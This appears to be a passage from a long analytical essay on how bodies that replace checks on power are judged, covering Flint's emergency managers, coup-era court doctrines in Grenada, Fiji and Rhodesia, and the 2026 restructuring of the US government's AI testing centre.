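Blood tests may understate the exposure, however. Lead leaves the blood fairly quickly, and doctors usually test toddlers, while infants drinking formula made with tap water may take in the most. In *Flint Tooth Fairy (Flint Assessment of In-Utero and At-Risk Young)* (2024), Cambri, Goldsworthy and colleagues, including Hanna-Attisha, therefore call routine screening a poor indicator of lead from water. They planned to measure lead in shed baby teeth instead.

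The deaths were from Legionnaires' disease, which is caused by bacteria. Officials counted about 90 cases in the surrounding county in 2014 and 2015, twelve of them fatal. Corroding iron pipes use up the chlorine that controls the bacteria. In 2018, Zahran and colleagues attributed about 80 percent of the cases in Flint to the change of water. The state health department disputed their work and pointed to one hospital where many of the patients had stayed. Both explanations could be right, because the hospital used city water. State officials knew of the outbreak by early 2015, but Snyder did not announce it until January 2016.

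### The task force's answer

In October 2015 Snyder appointed five people to investigate the Flint water crisis. Their report, released the following March, found that the causes lay "primarily at the feet of the state", as quoted in *Flint Water Advisory Task Force Issues Final Report on Flint Water Crisis* (Torrence, 2016). The task force held the Department of Environmental Quality mainly responsible for the contamination and said the health department's slow analysis of its own data had prolonged the crisis. It also found that appointed managers, not elected officials, had decided to use the river. The task force interviewed 63 people, but *Flint task force report says Gov. Snyder relied on bad information* (Michigan Public, 2016) notes that they took part voluntarily and not under oath.

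The task force concluded that the managers had "replaced local representative decision-making" and so removed the checks that came with it, according to the summary in Colorlines' *Flint Water Advisory Says Crisis is a 'Story of Government Failure'*. It therefore held the state accountable for the managers' decisions, according to MIRS News Service's *Flint task force slams EM law, all levels of government* (2016).

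Flint's voters had few ways to hold Governor Snyder accountable. The city had about one percent of Michigan's population. Snyder won a second term in November 2014, before the contamination became known, and term limits kept him from running again. In November 2015 Flint voted out Mayor Walling, who had vouched for the water but lacked the power to change it.

Prosecutors charged Earley and Ambrose in 2016 and again in 2021, but the state's supreme court ruled in 2022 that the procedure behind the second set of charges was invalid, and neither man stood trial. In 2019 federal appeals judges denied the two managers immunity from a civil suit by residents. A settlement of about $626 million followed, most of it paid by the state, compared with the roughly $5 million the managers had expected the city to save by using the river.

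### Expertise as a reason to replace a council

The argument for managers is that city councillors can promise pensions that their successors will have to fund, and that they lose votes when they cut services. An outsider who never faces the city's voters can make those cuts. Judge Rogers wrote that local officials had most often "led the localities into their difficult situations".

Detroit's history partly supports this argument. Its leaders had borrowed about $1.4 billion for pensions on risky terms, and a jury convicted a former mayor of corruption in 2013. But the city had also lost more than half of its population since 1950, and the state had cut the revenue it shared with cities. Better officials might have delayed the city's insolvency without preventing it.

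Detroit is also the managers' best result. Kevyn Orr, a bankruptcy lawyer, took charge of the city in March 2013 and filed for bankruptcy on its behalf in July, when it owed about $18 billion. The city left bankruptcy in December 2014 after shedding about $7 billion of that debt. It then balanced its budgets, and the state ended active financial oversight in 2018.

A columnist for Michigan Public (2016) called emergency management an utter failure in Flint but agreed that it had worked in Detroit, possibly because Orr created some checks of his own and worked under intense public scrutiny. Bankruptcy added a stronger check, because a federal judge had to approve the plan and creditors, unions and pensioners had lawyers to contest it. No comparable hearing took place before Flint changed its water source.

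Results elsewhere were less impressive. Ed Kurtz, who later prepared the switch to the river, was Flint's state financial manager from 2002 to 2004, but the city needed another manager by 2011. Hamtramck also returned to state control. Managers ran the Detroit schools from 2009, but in 2016 the legislature still had to spend $617 million to separate the district from its old debts. These cases don't show what would have happened without managers, because the state sent them to the places in most trouble.

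Public Act 436 required Flint's emergency managers to know about budgets but gave them authority over everything the city did. Task force member Matthew Davis, a physician, told Michigan Public (2016) that the managers lacked the experience to choose a water source. Ken Sikkema, the task force's co-chair and a former Republican leader of the state senate, objected in Michigan Public's *Task force* (2016) that the law gave managers "virtually dictatorial control" but little support on matters outside finance.

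More technical knowledge in the manager's office might not have been enough, because the state agency that employed water specialists was also wrong. Both Walling and the managers believed its assurances. The council had no specialists either, but its members heard complaints from people who drank the water and would vote again. Financial expertise is a fair reason to give an outsider control over a city's spending, but a weaker reason to deprive the council of any way to raise a health danger that the outsider has missed.

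### *Phillips v. Snyder*

Voters and local officials from Detroit, Flint and other cities sued in March 2013. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, rejected their remaining claims in September 2016. The three judges accepted that a manager's powers arguably displaced all the powers of local officials, but held that the federal Constitution did not forbid this.

The plaintiffs mainly claimed a fundamental right to elect whoever made their local laws. Rogers answered that cities are subdivisions of a state, which has "absolute discretion" over how to allocate their powers. In *Sailors v. Board of Education* (1967), the United States Supreme Court had let Michigan use a basically appointive system for a county school board. That decision covered only officers who did not legislate, but in 1970 the Court had rejected the distinction between administrative and legislative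 officers as unworkable. The plaintiffs also cited *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), in which the Court wrote of every citizen's right to take part in choosing state legislatures. Rogers read that case as requiring votes to count equally in any election a state holds, while leaving the state free not to hold one.

This did not fully answer the plaintiffs' argument, because Michigan had continued to hold the elections. Their lawyer, John Philo, told Michigan Public (2016) that if people elect officials, "they have to have the power of the office to which they were elected". Rogers counted the survival of the offices in the law's favour. He wrote that Public Act 436 did not remove anyone, and that councils could still petition against a manager or, after eighteen months, vote him out. The option of a vote had never become available in Flint.

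The judges then asked only whether the law was a rational way to deal with insolvent cities, and found that it was. They also rejected the claim that it punished voters for repealing Public Act 4, because under Michigan precedent the legislature could have re-enacted the same law. They thought the Constitution's guarantee of a republican form of government was a matter for Congress and the president, and knew of no case in which judges had used it to strike down a city's government structure.

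Strong figures supported the claim of racial disparity. In 2013 managers governed 52 percent of Michigan's African-American population, according to *Do desperate times call for desperate measures in the context of democracy*, an article on the law and voting rights. The trial judge dismissed every claim except the one alleging unconstitutional racial discrimination. The plaintiffs then agreed to drop that claim, keeping the right to bring it again, so that they could appeal the other dismissals immediately.

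The appeals judges therefore never decided whether the state had discriminated by race in choosing where to send managers. They considered race only under two other laws:

- The Voting Rights Act bars voting rules that deny or limit the vote because of race. The judges held that it does not cover a state's choice between electing and appointing officials. An earlier Supreme Court decision had left open the case of an appointed office that replaces an elected one in practice, but the plaintiffs had conceded that their officials kept some powers.
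- The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery, and courts have applied it to the "badges" of slavery too. The judges found no sufficiently direct link to race, because the law looked at a city's finances and the plaintiffs did not deny that their cities were in financial emergencies.

Snyder's press secretary said the ruling reaffirmed that "no one is being singled out", which overstated what the judges had decided. In *Brief in Opposition*, the state's lawyers opposed a further appeal and described the law as a temporary reorganisation of local government (Schuette, Lindstrom and Sherman, 2017). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2017. The last manager left office the following year, but the legislature did not repeal the act.

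## How substitute bodies are judged

The judges who upheld Michigan's emergency manager law and the task force that condemned the managers' record in Flint answered different questions. The judges decided whether the state could lawfully put an appointee in a council's place, while the task force examined what the appointees did with their power. Arguments about substitute bodies often mix up three questions:

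- Is the body lawful? That depends on who set it up and under what law.
- Do its acts bind people? A court with no right to exist may still have granted a divorce, and the couple may have remarried since.
- Do people accept it? They may obey a body they despise, or welcome one that has no legal basis.

The same substitute body can be judged very differently depending on the question asked. The judges of Norway's wartime Supreme Court went to prison for taking their seats, but most of the court's judgments stood, and litigants used it regardless of their opinion of it. Judges, governments and professional associations have developed tests for assessing such bodies, many of them after coups and occupations.

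### Necessity

In 1979 Maurice Bishop led a coup in Grenada and suspended the constitution. The regional court that had served the island stopped functioning there, so his government set up its own courts. In October 1983 soldiers killed Bishop and several of his ministers, and six days later American and Caribbean forces invaded. The governor-general took over and kept Bishop's courts running. The people on trial for the murders argued that these courts had no basis in the constitution and so could not try them.

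Grenada's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in *Mitchell v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, a case reported in 1986. Its president, J.O.F. Haynes, set five conditions for upholding an unconstitutional act, which the Court of Appeal of Fiji's *Republic of Fiji Islands v Prasad* (2001) quotes in full:

1. Exceptional circumstances that the constitution does not provide for must make immediate action imperative, to protect some vital function of the state.
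2. No other course of action is reasonably available.
3. The action is reasonably necessary for peace, order and good government, and goes no further than it has to.
4. It does not impair the just rights of citizens under the constitution.
5. Its sole effect and intention is not to consolidate or strengthen the revolution.

Whoever relies on necessity must prove these facts, and the court's approval lasts only as long as the necessity does. The Grenadian courts were therefore unconstitutional but temporarily valid. McIntosh writes in *Kelsen in the 'Grenada Court'* that Haynes said their validity would end once Grenada had taken effective steps to rejoin the regional court or had lawfully created another. Haynes assumed that the government would act "with reasonable despatch".

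The case for the doctrine is that a constitution exists to keep a state running, so judges should not read it as requiring the state to collapse. A country needs some court that can try people for murder. As McIntosh's *Legitimacy, Validity and the Doctrine of Necessity* (1986) explains, the trial judge reasoned that once the old court had stopped working, new ones became a public necessity. But the coup had stopped the old court from working, and none of the five conditions expressly prevents a ruler from relying on an emergency he caused.

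The fifth condition is also weaker than it looks, because it excludes only acts whose sole purpose is to strengthen the new rulers, and almost any measure has some other use. The appeal judges sat on a court that Bishop's government had created, so they were judging their own authority. The accused could not take the question to the Privy Council in London, because Grenada had abolished that appeal, as *Mitchell v Director of Public Prosecutions of Grenada* confirms. Nobody enforced the requirement of "reasonable despatch" either, and Grenada rejoined the regional court only in 1991, years after the trial.

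The judges in Fiji were stricter. On 19 May 2000 George Speight and his armed supporters stormed parliament and took the prime minister and members of his cabinet hostage. The constitution let the president declare an emergency on the cabinet's advice, but almost all of the cabinet were hostages. The crisis clearly met Haynes's first condition. Ten days later the head of the armed forces, Commodore Frank Bainimarama, took power and declared the constitution abolished.

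The Court of Appeal of Fiji held that necessity would have justified everything Commodore Bainimarama had to do to free the hostages and restore order, provided that he then returned to the constitution. It held that necessity could not justify permanently changing a constitution, let alone abolishing one. Of the two kinds of dictator Schmitt describes, the sovereign dictator who founds a new order and the commissarial dictator who acts to restore the existing one, necessity can therefore excuse only the second.

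### Effectiveness

A ruler who has abolished the constitution has to argue instead that effective control makes the new regime lawful. Pakistan's Supreme Court accepted this argument in *Dosso*, but the Privy Council, which heard final appeals from British territories, narrowed it in *Madzimbamuto v. Lardner-Burke* (1968).

The case came from Southern Rhodesia, a British colony whose white minority government under Ian Smith declared independence on 11 November 1965. Five days earlier, Smith's justice minister had detained Daniel Madzimbamuto without trial under a lawful state of emergency. The emergency would expire after three months unless the colony's assembly renewed it, and Britain had suspended the assembly. Smith's government renewed it anyway, under its own constitution, and kept Madzimbamuto in prison. His wife sued, but the Rhodesian judges largely accepted the renewed emergency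 powers, some because Smith was in effective control and others because somebody had to keep order.

Lord Reid, writing for the majority in London, did not deny that a successful revolution can make new law. He saw no reason to disagree with the result in *Dosso*, or in a similar case from Uganda, because those regimes had no rivals. But Britain was still trying to regain control of Rhodesia. If judges treated Smith's government as lawful, Britain would be acting unlawfully by opposing it. Lord Reid also rejected the argument from necessity, because the British parliament had taken back the power to make Rhodesia's laws and declared any others void. The detention was therefore illegal.

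This test is easy to apply but protects people unevenly, because it depends on whether the deposed government can keep contesting the takeover. Britain could do so easily from a distance, but a parliament whose members are in prison may have nobody to press its claim. The ruling also had little effect in Rhodesia. Smith's ministers did not appear at the hearing, and Rhodesian judges later decided that events had made his government the lawful one.

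Later judges also required popular consent. In the Grenadian case, Haynes held that a revolutionary government becomes lawful only if it is firmly established without a rival, people generally obey it, they do so out of support and not fear, and it does not appear oppressive or undemocratic. He wanted to avoid telling ambitious officers that a few years of armed control would make their rule lawful.

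Fiji's judges built on this in 2001. Chandrika Prasad, a citizen who had held no office, had asked the courts to declare that the 1997 constitution was still in force. By then an interim civilian government, which Bainimarama had installed, had been in power for about seven months. Under the test the judges adopted:

- The government must prove, to a high standard, that it is firmly in control and that the population as a whole agrees to this, openly or tacitly.
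- There must be no rival government. A rival does not need an army, so an elected government that is willing to return counts.
- People must be obeying because they accept the new rulers and not because they are afraid. Routine work such as collecting taxes or registering land proves little, since officials carry on with it under any regime.
- Long control makes acceptance more likely, and elections are powerful evidence of it. Judges assess all of this as it stands on the day of the hearing.

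The interim government failed to show that the public consented to its rule. Almost all its evidence came from officials, who described a working administration but said little about consent. Prasad's lawyers filed five volumes of statements from trade unions, religious groups, lawyers and others. Several said that emergency rules prevented them from protesting, and civil servants could not even wear blue to support a return to parliamentary democracy. A former minister said that at least 44 of the 71 members of the lower house still backed the deposed coalition.

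The IACL-AIDC Blog's *Landmark and Limitations* (2019) calls the judgment a landmark. The judgment's most useful step was to put the burden of proof on the government, because people who are forbidden to protest cannot easily prove that they object. But the judges found only that the government had failed to prove that most Fijians accepted it, not that most rejected it. The groups that gave evidence were also not a random sample of the public.

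Under this test, a ruler can still gain legal recognition by staying in power. The test has no equivalent of Haynes's fourth condition, because the judges thought oppression affected whether a regime deserves to rule, not whether it is legally the government. A regime that lasts for years and holds elections might therefore pass, and its recognition could be backdated. The Fijian judges discuss a Seychelles case in which a taxpayer challenged decrees that a government had issued in the year after a coup. Four years later, the judges in that case found that people had accepted the government and held that it had been lawful from the start.

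### Keeping marriages valid without accepting the ruler

The classic statement of de facto validity, which Pakistan's judges applied in 2009, comes from *Texas v. White* (1869). During the American Civil War, the secessionist government of Texas traded some of the state's United States bonds for supplies, and after the war Texas sued to recover them. As the Privy Council quotes it, the Supreme Court held that acts "necessary to peace and good order", such as those governing marriage, inheritance, transfers of property and remedies for injury, were generally valid even if they came from an unlawful government. Acts in support of the rebellion were generally void, so Texas could recover its bonds.

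The Philippines faced the same problem on a larger scale after the Second World War. Japan had kept the ordinary courts open, first under an Executive Commission of Filipinos and from October 1943 under a nominally independent republic. When American forces returned in October 1944, General Douglas MacArthur proclaimed that "all laws, regulations and processes" of any government other than the pre-war Commonwealth were void in the liberated areas. A Manila judge concluded that he could not continue a civil case begun under the republic, and one of the parties asked the Supreme Court to order him to proceed.

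Justice Feria (1945), in *Co Kim Cham v. Eusebio Valdez Tan Keh*, ruled that the case could continue because court decisions "not of a political complexion" had been valid during the occupation and remained so afterwards. He read MacArthur's word "processes" as excluding court proceedings, since a general should not be presumed to intend to break international law. He also reasoned that if liberation cancelled every judgment, people would not take disputes to court under an occupation, and convicted criminals might go free because the evidence against them had disappeared. Fire had already destroyed most of the country's court records.

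None of this helped the republic's claim to be a state. Feria called the republic a scheme to make Filipinos believe in Japan's generosity, and held that Japan could not give away sovereignty it did not have. According to a later ruling of the Supreme Court of the Philippines, two of his colleagues, Hilado and Perfecto, objected that only the political branches could decide whether the wartime governments had been de facto governments. But the Supreme Court of the Philippines (1947) pointed out that judges can find that a government was in actual control without deciding who was sovereign.

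It is hard to separate ordinary acts from political ones. In his dissent in the Rhodesian case, Lord Pearce proposed three limits. An act of an unlawful government could bind people if the orderly running of the state reasonably required it, if it did not impair their constitutional rights, and if it neither directly helped the usurpation nor conflicted with the lawful sovereign's policy. These limits are stricter than Haynes's fifth condition, and the Fijian judges adopted them almost word for word. But Lord Pearce would have upheld Madzimbamuto's detention, because he accepted the Rhodesian judges' finding that the country's orderly running required it. If imprisoning an opponent without trial can count as ordinary administration, the category offers little protection in the cases that matter most.

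Timing also matters. All the American cases came after the rebellion had failed, when validating a land sale could no longer help the rebels. If a court ruled the same way during a rebellion, people would know that they could safely deal with the usurper. But refusing to recognise a usurper's officials can harm people who had no part in the dispute. After the Rhodesian ruling, an English judge refused to recognise a couple's divorce because the judge who granted it had taken office after the declaration of independence, according to *De Facto Officials and "Usurpers"*, a comment in the McGill Law Journal.

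### Recognition and its refusal

Foreign governments and international bodies can sanction an unlawful authority by refusing to treat it as lawful. The leading statement on this is the International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), known as the Namibia opinion. South Africa had governed Namibia under a League of Nations mandate, which the United Nations General Assembly ended in 1966. The Security Council later declared South Africa's continued presence illegal. The court advised that UN members had to recognise this illegality and avoid dealings that implied the administration was lawful.

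The judges made an exception for acts, such as registering births, deaths and marriages, that other states could ignore only by harming the inhabitants. This applies de facto validity between states. The judges disagreed about how far the duty extended. In a separate opinion at the International Court of Justice, Judge Petrén agreed that states had to accept the end of the mandate, but he voted against the two parts of the ruling that set out what other states had to do.

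Crimea's parliament shows how the idea applies to an oversight institution. On 27 February 2014, armed men without insignia seized its building. Members met inside without reporters, dismissed the regional government, called a referendum on Crimea's status and made Sergei Aksyonov prime minister, although his party held only three of the hundred seats. Ukraine's constitution required the Ukrainian president's consent to the appointment. Ukraine's parliament dissolved the Crimean one on 15 March, but the referendum went ahead the next day. In the official count, almost 97 percent voted to join Russia, which annexed the territory two days later.

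Most of the members had won their seats lawfully, so nobody had installed a new parliament. The case is closer to what the occupiers of Norway wanted from the Storting in 1940. King Haakon's answer that a parliament's vote counts only if its members are free to refuse applies here too.

On 27 March 2014 the General Assembly voted by 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to call on states not to recognise any change in Crimea's status based on the referendum. Unlike the Namibia opinion, the resolution did not rest on a Security Council decision, because Russia had vetoed the draft. Ukraine went further and declared the acts of the occupation authorities invalid. From 2016, however, it let parents prove a child's birth in Crimea through a quick court procedure, and some Ukrainian judges cited the Namibia exception when they applied that procedure.

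Refusing recognition denies an unlawful authority legal title but does not remove it from power. Namibia became independent only in 1990, and Russia still held Crimea a decade after annexing it. Refusal may also weaken with time. Green, in *Rhodesian Independence*, concluded from a dispute over Rhodesian banknotes that outside states may gradually accept an unlawful situation out of necessity. Recognition is also weak evidence of popular consent, as the case of Iraq's unelected Governing Council showed.

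### Independence

The tests so far concern where a body's authority comes from, but a lawful body can still be useless as a check if the people it oversees control it. Two international standards deal with this problem. The UN General Assembly endorsed the Paris Principles for national human rights institutions in 1993, and the international association of state auditors adopted the Mexico Declaration for auditors in 2007.

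| | Paris Principles | Mexico Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Any procedure that ensures broad representation of society; government officials may take part only as advisers | A process that keeps the head of the audit office independent of the executive |
| Tenure | An official act sets a definite term, which may be renewable | Long, fixed terms; removal only by a process independent of the executive |
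| Budget | Enough money for its own staff and premises, without financial control that could affect independence | The executive does not control the money; the auditor can appeal directly to the legislature for more |
| Publication | The institution may address the public directly | The auditor decides what reports contain and when they appear, and may publish them once delivered |

A government can silence a critic without dismissing anyone, by cutting the budget, delaying a report or letting a term run out. All four protections are therefore needed, since a government that controls any one of them can use it to pressure the rest. Tunisia's electoral commission lacked at least two after April 2022, because the president appointed its members and could dismiss them in certain cases.

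Neither standard is a treaty, and neither has rules for an emergency in which a government replaces a whole institution at once. The Paris Principles also do not spell out how a member may be dismissed. The standards are better at identifying vulnerable bodies than at predicting which ones will give in, because formal independence is an imperfect guide to conduct. Stuart Bowen, whom the US defense secretary chose to inspect the occupation of Iraq, became a persistent critic, while the Iraqi integrity commission's place in the constitution did not protect it.

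### Seven criteria

Seven criteria follow from these tests. All of them can be checked against documents and events, without having to guess at a ruler's motives:

- Legal basis: a law that bound the authority before the emergency allowed it both to remove the members and to install others.
- Real necessity: the danger was real, and the existing members could not have stayed while the authority dealt with it.
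- Separate appointer: someone other than the people under oversight chose the substitute.
- Limited mandate: the substitute could do only what could not wait for the original body's return.
- Outside review: a court or other body that the authority did not control could examine the replacement and enforce its findings.
- Fixed end: the arrangement had an end date that the authority could not extend alone.
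- Return: the removed members, or freely elected successors, got their powers back.

The second, fourth and sixth criteria come from the necessity cases, and the third comes from the independence standards. The last criterion is based on the Fijian judges' point that the constitution revives when the crisis ends. Public acceptance is not on the list because it is hard to measure while a government restricts protest.

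In the table, Norway refers to the replacement of its Supreme Court, Pakistan to the replacement of judges in 2007, Iraq to the Governing Council, and Michigan to Flint's emergency managers. Several entries are debatable.

| | Prussia | Norway | Pakistan | Iraq | Tunisia | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Partly: judges upheld half the decree | No | No | Partly: UN backing, but Hague limits | No: went beyond Article 80 | Yes: state law |
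| Real necessity | Partly: real disorder, but the ministers could have stayed | No | No | Partly: the old state had collapsed | Partly: a real crisis, but not in the courts or electoral commission | Partly: real insolvency, but not in every field |
| Separate appointer | No | No | No | No: the occupier had the final say | No | Partly: the governor chose, but the manager also ran the city |
| Limited mandate | Partly: until February 1933 | No | No | Yes: the occupier could block it | No | No |
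| Outside review | Partly: a ruling without enforcement | No | Only afterwards | Partly: of oil money | Partly: rulings ignored | Yes, but narrow |
| Fixed end | No | No | No | Yes, from November 2003 | No | Partly: a council vote after 18 months |
| Return | No | Yes, in 1945 | Yes, in 2009 | No, except the audit board | No | Yes, in stages |

The cases are most alike in who chose the substitute. In five of the six, the authority that had been subject to the old institution's checks either chose the substitute or had the final say over the choice. Michigan is a partial exception, since the governor was not part of the city government that Flint's council oversaw. But the emergency manager did the work of both mayor and council, so nobody in the city was left to check him.

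A limited mandate does not always count in a body's favour. Iraq's Governing Council had a limited mandate because Bremer could veto its decisions, but that veto also meant it could not restrain him. In Prussia, judges set limits that protected the dismissed ministers until the president overrode those limits.

### Where the tests disagree

Michigan's emergency manager law does well on legality but badly on independence. A legislature passed it, judges upheld it and the elected councils regained their powers, yet during the water crisis nobody in Flint could overrule the manager. Pakistan's 27th Amendment, which parliament properly passed, raises the same problem without any emergency. Tests of legality can establish whether the authority had permission, but they were not designed to show whether the new body can do the old one's job.

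In Norway, lawfulness and de facto validity diverged. The substitute court fails six of the seven criteria, but the restored authorities let nearly all its routine judgments stand. They had no reason to punish tenants and creditors for the judges' conduct. Pakistan's judges made the same distinction in 2009, when they removed the unlawful appointees but kept their judgments.

The UN Security Council approved Iraq's Governing Council, but Iraqis did not elect it. In Tunisia, polling suggested that most people welcomed the president's takeover in July 2021, but an international court later found that it violated the constitution. Under the Fijian test, Tunisia's later elections would count as evidence of acceptance, though turnout of 11 percent and the absence of most serious challengers from the ballot would weaken that evidence considerably.

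These conflicts arise mainly because each test protects a different interest. The necessity test protects the state from collapse, and the effectiveness test makes clear to citizens and officials whose orders count. De facto validity protects people who had to deal with whoever was in charge. Refusing recognition preserves the rights of those who lost power, and the independence standards protect the public from oversight bodies that will not do their job. A body's ruling can therefore deserve obedience in a divorce case but not in a dispute about the body's own existence.

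Timing also matters, because a court that rules during an emergency has to predict whether the danger is real and whether the ruler will leave. It also usually has more to fear than a court that rules afterwards, when the answers are known. Pakistan's judges accepted General Zia's promise of elections in 1977, when nobody could prove that he would wait until 1985 to hold them. A date fixed in advance and a separate appointer are useful criteria because a judge can check both on the first day.

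### Do courts only ratify the winner?

Sceptics can argue that the legal tests only supply reasons for a result soldiers have already settled, because judges have a long record of approving whoever held power. Pakistan's highest court ruled on six takeovers while the ruler responsible was still in office, and upheld five. Uganda's High Court accepted a prime minister's 1966 seizure of power as a victorious revolution. Lesotho's High Court recognised the government that took power in a 1986 coup, partly because crowds had celebrated in the streets. The army overthrew that government four years later, and Lesotho's courts recognised its successor too.

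That record is partly a result of replacing judges. Zia and Musharraf both removed judges before their cases were decided, so some of these approvals came from courts the ruler had already reshaped. The approvals are better evidence of what happens to courts under pressure than of how judges would have ruled if left alone.

Some judges did rule against the government. The Privy Council ruled against Smith from London, where he could not dismiss the judges. Germany's State Court preserved some of the dismissed Prussian government's powers, and Tunisia's Administrative Court suspended 49 dismissals despite a decree that barred appeals. The Fijian case is the best counterexample because the government lost in court even though it controlled the country.

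Unusual conditions made that possible. The interim government had brought the appeal itself, and its lawyer promised that the government would do its best to restore constitutional rule if it lost. It had left the courts largely intact and had not made the appeal judges swear a new oath. The judges travelled to Fiji for the hearing, so they were probably less exposed to government pressure than local judges would have been.

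Even then, the government obeyed only in part. The constitution remained in force, but the president dissolved the deposed parliament instead of recalling it. The interim prime minister, Laisenia Qarase, won the election that followed. When a challenge to these events reached the Court of Appeal of Fiji, the government's side argued that the election had made the questions moot.

Bainimarama seized power again in 2006, this time from Qarase. On 9 April 2009, Fiji's Court of Appeal ruled in *Qarase v Bainimarama* that his government was unlawful. The next day the president abolished the constitution and dismissed every judge in the country.

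A ruling can therefore restrain a government that still wants a court's approval, but it has little immediate force against one ready to do without courts. It may still matter later. For example, the order that seven Pakistani judges issued on 3 November 2007 later became the ground for proceedings against colleagues who had sworn Musharraf's oath.

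## The United States AI testing centre in 2026

The seven criteria come from coups, occupations and declared emergencies. In 2026 President Donald Trump's administration changed the leadership, chain of command and public role of the US government's AI testing centre, mainly on grounds of national security. It did not declare an emergency, so the case is a test of whether a government can take similar steps with its ordinary powers.

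The stakes were lower than in the earlier cases. Nobody went to prison or lost an elected office, and the centre had never had the power to stop a company from releasing a model. But it was the main federal body that tested AI models before release and told the public what it found.

### A centre without a statute

The Commerce Department created the centre under President Joe Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

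The centre tests the most capable AI models for abilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Developers take part voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, have worked with the centre since the Biden administration. Because it is a civilian agency, it could also share results with outside researchers. In September 2025, for example, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them much easier to hijack than American models.

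Transformer's July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, says the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but that neither the government nor the companies are legally required to listen to it. Its budget for fiscal 2026 was $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, gets six to eight times as much, depending on the account.

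The shortage of money matters more as testing gets harder. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Testers who do not examine every step can miss a serious mistake.

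No act of Congress established the centre, so the administration can rename, move or close it, and its director has no fixed term or protection from removal.

### Four days in April

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns was a former researcher at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. According to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, the White House asked him to resign, and some officials attributed the request to the dispute. Several outlets reported the removal as fact, but the explanation comes from officials the newspaper does not name. Burns might have had a conflict of interest in testing Anthropic's models, but the administration could have seen that before it appointed him.

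In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Unnamed people told the Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI.

### The order of 2 June

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. For this one, Executive Order 14409, Trump cited only his general authority under the Constitution and the laws, and no emergency statute. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the main work on frontier models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the military's signals intelligence agency) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA. They had sixty days to set up two things:

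- A classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out or support cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- A voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to those models for up to thirty days before sharing them with other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose.

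The order requires the three agencies to consult several officials, including NIST's director, but does not mention the testing centre. It also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

This programme was narrower than the centre's because it covered cyber capabilities but not biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as part of a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to AI security. The gaps it lists are that major developers could decline to take part, that the review might be too short to find the dangers, and that the order provides no new money. But it also notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not require public reporting on tests, and that some developers had no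 agreement. The centre had published by choice, so officials could stop publication without breaking any rule.

### The reports stop

About a week after Trump signed the order, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited by the Journal. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. Some of his colleagues reportedly resented his growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

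A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper that numerous agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. In the reply quoted, she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. There is better evidence that the reports stopped than there is about who ordered the halt. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and the Associated Press found in November that they had not resumed.

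The centre continued to test models for the government. In June the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and Transformer reports that the centre appears to have tested one of them days earlier. The centre's lead, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on that model's capabilities. But according to Transformer, the outcome depended mainly on a contest for influence among people close to the president. As long as the centre's findings stay inside the government, outsiders cannot tell whether officials followed or ignored them.

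The Associated Press reports that Burns's successor resigned after a few months, but it does not give a date or a reason. Since then, the director of NIST has also been the centre's acting head.

### A voluntary framework nobody outside can read

The agencies finished the framework in early August, an official told CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House did not publish it. It was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who may see it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's testers depend on developers sharing models with them.

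Critics on the left and right doubt that the framework is voluntary. In August, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, called it voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had made a similar argument in June, citing the restrictions on Anthropic's Fable and the government's request that OpenAI limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few American companies.

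An essay in Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme that lacked a basis in statute. Courts are a weaker check on informal requests, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill may comply rather than sue.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* gives the order more credit. It argues that any serious review system would need a government benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that such a benchmark is a sturdier base than Biden's 2023 order provided. Keeping the benchmark classified also stops developers from training their models to pass it, but prevents independent researchers from finding errors in it.

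### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord in which the companies promised internal controls and outside audits. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

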